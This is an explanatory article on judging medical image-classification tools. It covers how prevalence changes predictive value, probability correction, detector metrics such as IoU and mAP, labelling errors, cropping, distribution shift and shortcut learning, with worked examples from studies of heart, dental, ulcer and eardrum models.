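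A precision-recall curve shows the tool's precision at each level of sensitivity as the threshold changes. The area under it is a single number, like the AUC, but random scores give an area equal to the prevalence instead of 0.5, which is a large difference for rare conditions. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a published model that reads electrical traces of the heart in 45,878 hospital patients. For any structural heart disease, which 47 percent had, the AUC was 0.79 and the precision-recall area was 0.77. For a narrowed aortic valve, which 5 percent had, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.78, but the precision-recall area was 0.14. The model ranks patients about equally well in both tasks, but a much larger share of its alarms for a narrowed valve would be false.

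*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the view, held by many engineers, that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever classes are unequal. It shows that choosing models by this measure can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the condition is more common, at the expense of other patients. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the precision-recall curve is also imprecise when the sample is small and strongly imbalanced, as most single-device sets are. A developer with 24 ill patients learns more from the four raw counts with their intervals.

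### Ten thousand people at 2 percent prevalence

Suppose a health service takes the clinic's tool into villages where 2 percent of people have the condition, and nothing else changes. Among 10,000 people, 200 are ill and 9,800 are healthy. With a sensitivity of 20/24, the tool finds about 167 of the ill and misses 33. With a specificity of 21/24, it flags 1,225 of the healthy. Of the 1,392 people flagged, 12 percent are ill, compared with 87 percent in the clinic.

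The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, gives these results as the condition becomes rarer:

| Prevalence | Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy of clearing everyone | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 87% | 0.85 |
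| 20% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 87% | 95% | 26% | 0.40 |
| 2% | 87% | 98% | 12% | 0.21 |

As the condition becomes rarer, accuracy rises slightly while the predictive value falls sharply. When 2 percent of people are ill, the tool is less accurate than labelling everyone healthy, even though that would detect no one who is ill.

A tool with a predictive value of 12 percent can still be useful. The people it flags are six times as likely to be ill as the screened population overall, so the service would need about eight proper examinations to find each case, compared with 50 if it examined everyone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the examination, because a finger-prick blood test would only inconvenience the 1,225 healthy people flagged, while giving them all biopsies would do real harm.

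Even if the tool caught all 200 ill people, the predictive value would rise only to 14 percent. For half of the flagged people to be ill, specificity would have to rise from 87.5 to 98.3 percent. The clinic's estimate of specificity is also imprecise, with an interval of 69 to 96 percent. The tool could therefore flag anywhere from about 425 to 3,040 healthy villagers, which would put the predictive value between 5 and 28 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in sensitivity.

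When most of the people screened are healthy, negative results look much better than they are. Of the people the tool clears, 99.6 percent are healthy, but so are 98 percent of all the villagers. The best oral cancer network had a negative predictive value of 97.2 percent in a test set where 83.5 percent of the images were not suspicious. This is a real gain, but readers need both figures to see how large it is.

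### Correcting a stated probability

Some apps show a probability instead of a verdict. If the clinic's network, trained on equal numbers, gives a villager a score of 0.80, the villager's chance of being ill is nowhere near 80 percent. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use it in a form that multiplies the probability of each class by its new share of the population divided by its old share, and then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

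- ill: 0.80 × (0.02 / 0.50) = 0.032
- healthy: 0.20 × (0.98 / 0.50) = 0.392
- corrected probability of illness: 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.392) = 0.075

The corrected figure is about 7.5 percent. The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so AUC doesn't change, but any threshold has to be adjusted along with the scores. An old score of 0.5 becomes 0.02. If the service kept a threshold of 0.5 after the correction, it would flag only people whose original score was above 0.98.

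Class weights and oversampling create the same distortion even when the training images have a realistic prevalence, because the network learns as if half of the people were ill. In one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, 4 percent of adults had undiagnosed diabetes. Oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, from 0.027 to 0.162. Developers easily overlook this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE reported any measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

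The heart model overestimated the risk of all eleven individual conditions. Its average predicted risks ranged from 28 to 42 percent, although the conditions occurred in only 0.6 to 22 percent of patients. For a narrowed aortic valve, it predicted an average risk of 40 percent, but 5 percent of patients had the condition. Otabor and colleagues corrected the outputs using only the prevalences in the model's original training data. This reduced the gap for the valve condition from 35 percentage points to half a point and brought the average predicted risk for every condition within six points of its prevalence.

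The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly right for the original population, but neural networks are often overconfident. It also assumes that ill people look the same in both places, as do healthy people, and that only their proportions differ. Rebalancing the training data with artificial cases breaks this second assumption. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found with tabular data that the correction works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases change what the rare class looks like. Fitting a new curve from scores to outcomes on real, labelled cases worked better.

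A service also needs to know the new prevalence. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), which covers 30 medical classification tasks, reports that developers can estimate it accurately from the new images without labelling them. One simple method starts from the share of people flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

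In the villages the tool flags 13.9 percent of people, and the formula gives the correct prevalence of 2 percent. But if specificity fell from 87.5 to 85 percent, perhaps because of a different phone, the tool would flag 16.4 percent. A service that still assumed the old specificity would then calculate a prevalence of 5.5 percent, almost three times the true figure. Without some labelled patients from the new place, the service couldn't tell whether the illness was more common there or the test was less accurate.

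### Are sensitivity and specificity fixed?

All the village figures depend on sensitivity and specificity staying as they were in the clinic. Textbooks generally accept this assumption, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating the two as inherently stable "for all intents and purposes". The argument is sound as arithmetic, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who are ill, so adding healthy people to the sample can't change it.

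When prevalence differs between two settings, sensitivity and specificity usually differ too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases vary in severity, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between ill and healthy. A hospital clinic sees many advanced cases, which are easy to detect. In the general population, a larger share of the ill have mild disease, so sensitivity tends to be lower. Specificity tends to be higher there because fewer of the healthy people are borderline or have another complaint that resembles the disease.

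The choice of healthy people also matters. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97 percent. In a second study, of the general population, they are 72 and 92 percent. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10 percent chance of infection, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection based on the first study's figures and a 50 percent chance based on the second's. Using the right prevalence doesn't correct the estimate if sensitivity and specificity were measured in people unlike the doctor's patients.

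These figures are invented, but real tests vary too. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses and found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity did not change in a consistent direction. The researchers attribute the pattern to things that change along with prevalence, such as the mix of patients, and prevalence itself is unlikely to be the cause.

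A larger analysis, of 6,909 test studies, also found an association with prevalence, but CMAJ's *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence* objects that it pooled different tests for different conditions. Doctors need very specific tests where a disease is rare, so a pattern could appear across tests even if no single test's accuracy changed with prevalence. The objection applies less to Leeflang and colleagues, who looked for the effect within each meta-analysis.

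The likely changes in the sensitivity and specificity of the clinic's tool would partly cancel out in its predictive value. If the villagers' milder illness lowered sensitivity to 60 percent while specificity rose to 92 percent, the tool would flag 120 ill people and 784 healthy ones. Its predictive value would be 13 percent, about the same as before. But it would miss 80 of the 200 ill people instead of 33, and the service wouldn't find out unless it also examined some of the people the tool had cleared.

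## What bounding boxes change

The village calculation gave each person one result. Many tools instead assess parts of a photograph, inside bounding boxes, and are scored per box, tooth or lesion. We can't use such a score to predict how the tool will do on the next patient without knowing how the results for the boxes combine into one result for the patient.

Developers use bounding boxes in three ways. Some train a detector, a network that draws boxes, to find lesions, so its errors are diagnostic errors. Others train a detector to find an organ, such as the cervix or a tooth, and crop the photograph to it for a separate classifier, which receives a bad image when the detector makes a mistake. In some studies a person marks the region by hand, for example the nail bed. The reported accuracy then excludes the errors a detector would make in finding the region, and it depends on work that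 somebody would have to repeat for every new patient.

### How a detector learns to draw boxes

To train a detector, people first draw a rectangle around every lesion in the photographs and name what it contains. *Pressure Ulcer Categorisation using Deep Learning* (Fergus, Chalmers and colleagues, 2022) explains the next steps in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that the team trained to find and grade pressure ulcers. These wounds form where a bed or chair presses on the skin for too long.

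The network covers the picture with candidate boxes, called anchors, in nine combinations of size and shape at each point. The training program compares every anchor with the boxes that people drew. An anchor that overlaps a drawn box by more than half becomes an example of a lesion, and one with almost no overlap becomes an example of background. The network learns to tell lesions from background and to shift an anchor's edges towards the drawn box, so its loss combines classification and position errors. A second stage then assigns a class, such as the grade of the ulcer, to the candidates most likely to contain a lesion. Several boxes often cover the same lesion, so the program keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

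Mask R-CNN also outlines each object pixel by pixel. YOLO ("you only look once") detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, without a separate stage for proposing candidates. All of these detectors give each box a confidence score, and the developer chooses the score below which the program discards boxes.

### When a box counts as correct

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with those drawn by people, usually by intersection over union:

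IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

An IoU of 1 means that the boxes coincide, and 0 that they don't touch. The usual cutoff for a correct box is 0.5.

This threshold is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a lesion fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The two share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47. The lesion counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, although a dentist would know which lesion the box marked. For a lesion 20 pixels wide, an error of only 4 pixels in each direction gives the same IoU.

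Medical researchers therefore often loosen the rule. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024) uses cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.5, which it considers more suitable for small lesions. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of expert recommendations, advises using IoU when a rough outline matters and not just position. But if a position-based rule counts a box as correct whenever it contains the lesion's centre, a detector can score well by drawing enormous boxes, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out.

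The choice of cutoff can change a detector's score severalfold. *OralDetect* (Dai, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a new dental detector on 805 photographs of cracked teeth from a collection kept out of training. The detector's F1 score was 0.33 with a cutoff of 0.1 and 0.085 with a cutoff of 0.3. At the 0.1 cutoff, it found 78 percent of the cracks, but about four in five of its boxes were wrong.

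Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's results over all confidence levels. A program sorts the boxes from the whole test set from most to least confident and goes down the list, recording the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) at each correct box. Suppose there are four lesions and the detector draws five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth in the list are correct. The precision at those three boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4. The missed lesion counts as 0, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

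Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average precision averaged over all classes of object. With a cutoff of 0.5 it is written mAP50. A stricter version also averages over cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95. By this measure, the detector by Dai and colleagues reached 0.60 on mouth photographs, the highest of the 13 detectors they compared. Readers need to check the formula as well as the name. According to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a well-known 2018 contest on cell images used "mean average precision" for a different quantity, and influential later papers copied this usage.

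### From boxes to a verdict on a person

mAP measures how well a tool finds lesions, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the tool is right about 60 percent of patients. If ten ill people have 20 lesions between them, eleven in one person and one in each of the others, a detector that finds only the eleven has found 55 percent of the lesions but 10 percent of the patients. A detector that finds only the other nine has found 45 percent of the lesions but 90 percent of the patients.

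If every test photograph shows a lesion, the score doesn't reflect the false boxes a detector would draw on photographs of healthy people. Suppose a detector finds 80 of the lesions in 100 photographs that show one lesion each, and draws one false box for every five photographs. Of its 100 boxes, 80 are correct, so its precision is 80 percent. If the test set also includes 900 photographs of healthy people, with false boxes at the same rate, only 80 of 280 boxes are correct and precision falls to 29 percent.

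The simplest way to turn boxes into a result for each person is to flag anyone with at least one box above the confidence cutoff. If a tool wrongly marks 2 percent of healthy teeth, and its errors on different teeth are independent, this rule will flag 1 − 0.98²⁸, or 43 percent, of healthy people with 28 teeth. The rule also raises sensitivity. A person with three decayed teeth, each with a 60 percent chance of detection, has a 94 percent chance of being flagged.

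Human readers have the same problem. *Accuracy of smartphone photographs for detecting active carious lesions in orthodontic patients* attributes their low specificity in finding tooth decay from phone pictures partly to how patients were counted, since one misjudged tooth made a patient with no decay count as diseased.

Some studies report sensitivity at a given number of false boxes per image. *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN* (Famouri, Morra and colleagues, 2021) reports that its detector found 77 percent of masses in breast X-rays, with an average of two false boxes per image. That may help a radiologist who checks each box. But if the false boxes were spread randomly across images, 86 percent of healthy images would contain at least one, so a tool that flagged everyone with a box would send most healthy people for examination.

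Low, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility of One-Stage Instance Segmentation for Detecting Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders*, did score whole photographs. They collected 1,500 pictures of mouths, half showing disorders that can turn into cancer, and trained a YOLOv8 model on 1,200. On the remaining pictures, its sensitivity was 75 percent and its specificity was 49 percent, so it did no better than chance on mouths without these disorders. The pictures were split by image, so leakage may have inflated even these figures.

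The detector drew no box on 12 of the 300 test pictures, and the team left these out of the calculation. The team estimates that counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity to between 69 and 72 percent. The omission matters more for screening a population where most mouths are healthy, because drawing no box would usually be correct. The study can't show how often the detector would do this for healthy mouths, because the comparison pictures all showed other lesions, including 54 of cancer.

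### Errors in the training boxes

Detectors learn from boxes that people drew, often quickly and after work. Even a tight box contains background, because a round lesion fills only 79 percent of the smallest square around it. If the annotator leaves a margin one-fifth of the lesion's width on every side, the lesion fills 40 percent of the box.

Famouri and colleagues measured the effect of loose boxes by enlarging the boxes in their training images to as much as six times the original size. Up to eight times as many anchors then counted as examples of a lesion, though many presumably contained only normal tissue. At two false boxes per image, sensitivity on accurately boxed test images fell from 77 to 65 percent. Moderate enlargement did little harm, and a matching rule that also considered the distance between box centres prevented the loss even at the greatest enlargement.

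Inconsistent boxes can do more damage when there is little training data. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) trained models on 20 samples to outline organs, using boxes as guides. Moving the box edges by 3 to 5 percent of the image's pixels lowered the overlap with the true outline, scored from 0 to 100, from 92 to 85 in one collection and from 83 to 58 in a collection of spleen images.

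A lesion that nobody marked is worse than a badly placed box, because training treats it as background and the network learns to ignore others like it. Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients*, compared the two kinds of error on brain scans. They shrank, enlarged or moved the training boxes by up to 10 percent, or deleted 20 percent of the boxes for the smallest bleeds and 10 percent of those for medium-sized ones. The table gives the share of bleeds found with an IoU of at least 0.3, on 30 scans from the public collection used for training and on 18 from a hospital in Mainz:

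| Training boxes | Public collection | Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88% | 65% |
| Too small | 82% | 64% |
| Too large | 79% | 60% |
| Off centre | 83% | 62% |
| Some missing | 83% | 57% |

Of the box errors, missing boxes lowered performance the most in Mainz, although 18 scans are too few to rank the errors firmly. The change of hospital alone reduced performance by 22 points, more than any of the box errors did. The Mainz patients had more small bleeds, and some had skull fractures of a kind absent from the training scans.

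A shortage of boxes for a rare class is harder to study, because rare classes are also rare in the test set. Fergus and colleagues had 1,401 training boxes for category II ulcers and 432 for category III, and they attribute the poor results on category III to the shortage. Their figures support this only weakly. On photographs taken by nurses, at the lowest confidence cutoff, the F1 score was 0.29 for category III and only 0.36 for category II, which had more boxes than any other class. In the best run, the detector found 8 of the 11 category III ulcers in the test set, which gives a confidence interval of 43 to 90 percent for the detection rate. An mAP gives such a class the same weight as one with hundreds of examples.

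### Cropping before classifying

Cropping lets a small lesion fill the classifier's input and removes surroundings that might mislead the classifier. Low and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, DenseNet-121, to sort mouth photographs into seven groups. Its accuracy was 47.5 percent on whole pictures and 56.5 percent on pictures cropped by hand to the lesion. Half of the photographs belonged to one group, so always choosing that group would have scored 50 percent, which is better than the classifier did on whole pictures. With hand-cropped pictures and only two groups, accuracy reached 74 percent. The team concluded that a tool loses most of its purpose if a person has to find the lesion first.

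Automatic crops can work as well as manual ones when the lesion is already large in the frame. For a classifier of magnified skin images, *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) reports an average AUC of 0.912 without cropping, 0.930 with crops based on manual outlines, and 0.926 to 0.930 with crops based on outlines from three networks. *Skin Lesion Analysis Towards Melanoma Detection via End-to-end Deep Learning* (2018) reports a gain of about 2 percent in accuracy from cropping, but warns that results may suffer if the network outlines the lesion poorly.

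Cropping doesn't remove every misleading cue. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), networks classified magnified skin images with up to 88 percent accuracy, and with up to 77 percent accuracy from small patches that mostly showed plain skin or a black border. Something in the background, perhaps the lighting or the camera, correlated with the diagnosis, and a crop with a margin of skin would still contain it.

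Deleting the background altogether can also reduce accuracy. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) found that cropping to the animal gave more precise results than feeding whole frames to the network at higher resolution. When the researchers also painted the background inside the crop grey, balanced accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percent, depending on the network. The drop could mean that the networks had relied on the scenery or that the automatic mask had cut away useful parts of the animal, and the score alone can't show which.

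### How a new phone spoils the crop

Phones differ in how much of the scene they fit into the frame, and users hold them at different distances. More megapixels don't necessarily help, because most networks first shrink every picture to a fixed size. If the phone is twice as far away, the 20-pixel lesion from the earlier example becomes 10 pixels wide. The same 4-pixel error in each direction then gives an IoU of 0.22 instead of 0.47, and the crop misses almost two thirds of the lesion.

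In a two-stage tool, the detector's errors also affect the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the detector crops 95 percent of photographs correctly, and the classifier is right about 85 percent of good crops and 50 percent of bad ones. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 50, or about 83 percent. If a new phone lowers the share of good crops to 80 percent, accuracy falls to 78 percent, although the classifier hasn't changed. A study that discards bad crops would still report 85 percent.

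The pressure ulcer detector had an mAP50 of 0.97 on its validation images, but on the stricter mAP it scored 0.80 for large objects and only 0.16 for small ones. District nurses around Liverpool then photographed patients' ulcers with their work phones for about nine months. The team removed blurred pictures, near-repeats and any without an ulcer, which left 216 of the original 1,016. At a confidence cutoff of 0.75, the detector found 31 percent of the ulcers, with an F1 score of 0.39. The team blamed poor light, awkward parts of the body and the distance at which nurses held the phone.

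They then cropped the same pictures by hand so that the ulcers appeared larger. The same detector at the same cutoff found 70 percent of the ulcers, and its F1 score rose to 0.68, although false boxes also rose from 16 to 45. The original framing had evidently caused much of the earlier failure.

Data leakage is another likely cause of the fall from 0.97, besides the difference between mAP and F1. The team expanded 858 pictures to 4,290 with altered copies before splitting them at random, so versions of the same picture could land in both the training and validation sets. This almost certainly inflated the validation score.

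One way to avoid bad crops is to control the framing when taking the picture. In *Automatic detection of oral cancer in smartphone-based images using deep learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with a "centered rule" for photographing mouths. This replaces a technical step with an instruction every user has to follow.

### A tooth detector tested in Finland and India

Most detectors for phone pictures of the mouth are at an early stage. *Deep Learning in Oral Hygiene* used YOLO models to find plaque in pictures from cheap and mid-range phones. *Two-step pipeline for oral diseases detection and classification* combined a detector with a classifier but had difficulty with small lesions. A review, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer*, describes such pilots as feasible but calls for larger groups of patients and external tests.

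Nedaei, Tiensuu and colleagues (2026), in *TLNM*, ran an external test of a Mask R-CNN that finds, outlines and numbers teeth. Their 1,272 training and test photographs came from 326 people in Finland, mostly secondary school students, who used their own phones or a surveyor's and received few instructions. The photographs showed the mouth from up to five angles. Four dentists and two senior dental students outlined the teeth, and the team split the data by participant.

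The team added two steps to the standard network. One corrects colour casts, ignoring blue gloves and the dark parts of the mouth. The other applies anatomical rules, allowing each tooth number only once per picture and deleting boxes inside other boxes. Together, the two steps raised F1 on the Finnish test pictures from 0.85 to 0.88.

The external test used 39 photographs from a dental college in India, all taken with an iPhone 15. The detector scored higher there on almost every measure:

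| | Finland, 89 pictures | India, 39 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AP50 for tooth outlines | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 96% | 94% |
| Recall | 82% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The external score was probably higher because the second set was easier, although shared images can also raise such a score. Nedaei and colleagues urge caution because the Indian pictures showed only the upper and lower jaws, while the Finnish ones also included front and side views. F1 rose only for the back teeth, from 0.88 to 0.97 for molars and from 0.86 to 0.94 for premolars, and stayed at 0.90 for front teeth. The team also suggests that the colour correction and the variety of phones and lighting in the Finnish data may have helped, but it didn't test either explanation on the Indian pictures.

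Dental students also made the test easier by choosing pictures that showed only permanent teeth and had dental problems, noise and artefacts similar to those in the Finnish set. The test therefore involved a new phone and new people, but not much of the other variation.

Unmarked teeth may also explain part of the gap. In a sample of 110 Finnish pictures, the annotators had missed 19 percent of the teeth. They missed at most 2 percent in views of the upper and lower jaws, but about 29 percent in the other views. The team corrected the test pictures, which raised their count from 1,143 to 1,365 teeth, but left the training pictures as they were. The network therefore learned from nearly complete labels for the upper and lower views, which were the only two in the Indian set. In Finland, its main error was missing teeth that were there, which is also what one would expect after training on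 pictures with unmarked teeth. Scoring the Finnish upper and lower views separately would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of views.

The detector locates and numbers teeth but doesn't identify disease. Nedaei and colleagues propose it as the first stage of tools that would check each tooth for decay or plaque. At the recall measured in Finland, such a tool would miss or misnumber 18 percent of the visible teeth before classification began.

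## Distribution shift, and two ways a classifier fails under it

The Indian test of the tooth detector changed the phone, the people and the camera angles at once, so we can't tell from its score what effect each change had. Most moves to a new clinic also change several things at once. The fourth premise in inferring reliability from a score was that new images resemble the old ones. They can differ in several ways, and each affects the score differently.

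### What can change between two clinics

Statisticians treat the photographs that a tool receives as draws from a joint probability distribution, p(x, y), where x is a photograph and y is the correct answer, ill or healthy. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use. It has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The first factor, p(y), is the prevalence. The second, p(x | y), describes how photographs look among ill people and among healthy people.

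In the village calculation only the prevalence changed, which lowered the positive predictive value but left sensitivity, specificity and AUC as they were.

A new phone changes p(x | y) because its pictures of both groups look different. A population with milder disease also changes it, even if the phone stays the same. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC can then all change.

The meaning of the labels can also change. If two clinics use different haemoglobin limits for anaemia, a patient can count as anaemic in one and healthy in the other. The tool's accuracy can then differ between the clinics even though it gives the same output for the same photograph, and a better camera won't fix this.

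Moving a model to a new setting usually combines several of these changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight image tasks with real shifts, four of them medical. It lists only a change of scanner for breast X-rays and only a change of staining for tissue slides. For chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, the equipment, the prevalence and the population all changed together.

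### Shortcuts

A network may do badly at a new hospital because it never learned to recognise the disease. Training reinforces anything that predicts the label, including features that predict it only in the training images. Relying on such features is called shortcut learning.

The best-known examples come from chest X-rays, where scanner software often stamps a hospital's code in the corner of the image. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 80 percent of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 20 percent at the second. A network that uses only the stamp, and flags everyone from the first hospital, will be right 80 percent of the time and have an AUC of 0.80. At a third hospital, with a different stamp, it will rank patients no better than chance.

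*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) brought the problem to wide attention with a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. During the pandemic, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reported that networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected less trouble with a second training set, which came from a single region, but networks trained on it also performed well on X-rays from the same source but badly on others. Besides hospital stamps, *RoentMod* lists pacemakers, tubes and other devices as cues, along with age and sex, which networks can estimate from an X-ray.

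Later work confirms that images still carry strong traces of their origin. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network sorted X-rays from four public collections by source almost perfectly, whereas random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

That result alone doesn't prove that a diagnostic network uses those traces, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. The review cites an experiment on tissue slides that suppressed information about the hospital in a model's internal representation. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In that model, most of the diagnostic information evidently didn't depend on knowing the hospital. According to the review, suppression can also remove useful medical information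 along with a shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for components of a chest X-ray network that respond to the hospital's stamp, and examines whether removing them would help the network or make it worse.

A network trained on photographs from one device in one clinic can't use a hospital stamp as a shortcut, because all the photographs come from the same place. But it can still use anything in the clinic's routine that differs between ill and healthy patients, such as the distance of the camera or the brightness of the lamp. An internal test can't detect this, because the held-back photographs were taken under the same routine.

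### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A distribution shift can make a classifier rank cases less accurately, or it can preserve the ranking but move the scores relative to the decision threshold.

The invented clinic's tool had an accuracy of 85 percent and an AUC of 0.92. Two bell curves of scores reproduce these figures closely. Put the threshold at 0, give each curve a standard deviation of 1, and let ill patients average +1 and healthy ones −1. For curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart,

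AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With d = 2, the AUC is 0.92, and 84 percent of each group falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Now suppose that the clinic tries two new phones. Phone A has stronger colours, which raise every score by 2. Phone B blurs the picture, which pulls the two averages in to +0.25 and −0.25. If half of the patients are ill, the results are:

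| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Phone A | 0.92 | over 99% | 16% | 58% |
| Phone B | 0.64 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The tool is almost equally accurate with the two phones, but it fails in different ways. With phone A it has a threshold failure, meaning that it still ranks ill patients above healthy ones as well as before, and moving the threshold from 0 to 2 would restore the full 84 percent accuracy. The problem with phone B is a ranking failure, because the tool has lost most of its ability to rank patients and no threshold would get more than 60 percent right.

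Accuracy can't distinguish the two failures, so an external test needs to include AUC as well. Sensitivity and specificity also help distinguish them, because a threshold failure raises one and lowers the other.

### Eardrums from three countries

Habib, Xu and colleagues (2023) found both failures in one experiment, reported in *Evaluating the generalizability of deep learning image classification algorithms*. They combined 1,842 eardrum images from three public collections, all taken with digital otoscopes, which are lighted cameras for looking into the ear canal. The networks had to tell normal ears from abnormal ones.

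| | Van, Turkey | Santiago, Chile | Ohio, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 848 | 540 | 454 |
| Abnormal | 32% | 33% | 61% |
| Condition | Acute or chronic middle ear inflammation | Chronic inflammation | Fluid behind the eardrum |
| Otoscope | Not stated | Firefly DE500 | Jedmed Horus+ |
| Doctors who labelled the images | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The team trained four standard networks on each collection, using 70 percent of its images for training, 10 percent for choosing the best epoch and 20 percent for the internal test. They then ran the finished networks on the other two collections. The average AUC was 0.95 in the internal tests and 0.76 in the external ones. That average hides large differences between pairs of places. The ranges below cover the four networks, each averaged over three runs:

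| Trained in | Tested in | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Turkey | 0.83–0.86 | 78–83% |
| Turkey | Chile | 0.84–0.89 | 62–80% |
| Turkey | Ohio | 0.64–0.81 | 65–75% |
| Chile | Chile | 1.00 | 100% |
| Chile | Turkey | 0.62–0.67 | 56–67% |
| Chile | Ohio | 0.82–0.90 | 67–81% |
| Ohio | Ohio | 0.98–0.99 | 92–96% |
| Ohio | Turkey | 0.57–0.69 | 52–66% |
| Ohio | Chile | 0.86–0.92 | 36–41% |

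The Chilean networks made no errors on Chilean images. On the Turkish images their accuracy was 56 to 67 percent, and since 68 percent of those ears were normal, calling every ear normal would have been more accurate. This was a ranking failure, because with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.67, no change of threshold could have made the networks good screening tools there.

The Ohio networks had even lower accuracy on the Chilean images, at 36 to 41 percent, but their AUCs there were between 0.86 and 0.92. They flagged every abnormal ear and nearly every normal one, with a specificity of 1 to 17 percent, compared with 89 to 96 percent on Ohio images. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a suitable threshold at an AUC of 0.90 would give both a sensitivity and a specificity of about 82 percent. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the threshold, and a later section discusses how to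 reset it.

The lower share of abnormal ears in Chile can't explain the collapse, because a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect specificity. Normal ears must have received higher scores in Chile than in Ohio, so something in the pictures had changed.

The Turkish networks scored lowest on images from their own dataset, but their scores fell the least on images from the other two. Their average AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.80, while the Chilean networks fell from 1.00 to 0.75 and the Ohio networks from 0.99 to 0.76. The Turkish networks had an easier external test, because only the other networks had to classify unfamiliar Turkish images, so the smaller drop doesn't show that they were the most reliable. They did worse than the other networks on the same external images, with an average AUC of 0.87 on Chilean images, where the Ohio networks reached 0.90, and about 0.74 on Ohio images,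 where the Chilean networks reached 0.87.

### What the perfect score in Chile was made of

Some of the apparent loss in accuracy arose because the original test scores were inflated. Viscaino, Maass and colleagues built the Chilean collection by filming the ears of 180 patients with one model of otoscope and taking 880 still frames from the videos (*Computer-aided diagnosis of external and middle ear conditions*, 2020). Habib and colleagues split 540 of these frames at random by image, so frames of one ear could land in both the training and test sets.

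Ndubuisi, Auat and Vallejo (2025), in *Validating Vision Transformers for Otoscopy*, measured the effect of such a split on ear videos from the same hospital. Their networks had to distinguish normal ears, earwax and two diseases. Accuracy was 99 to 100 percent when frames from one video could appear in both the training and test sets, and 82 to 83 percent when each patient's frames were kept in one set. The loss of about 17 points is at least twice the 3 to 8 points measured on brain scans, probably because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

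Leakage may have inflated the three-country result less than this, because that task was only to separate normal from abnormal. After Ndubuisi and colleagues corrected the split, their networks still recognised 98 to 99 percent of the normal frames, and most of the remaining errors confused one disease with the other.

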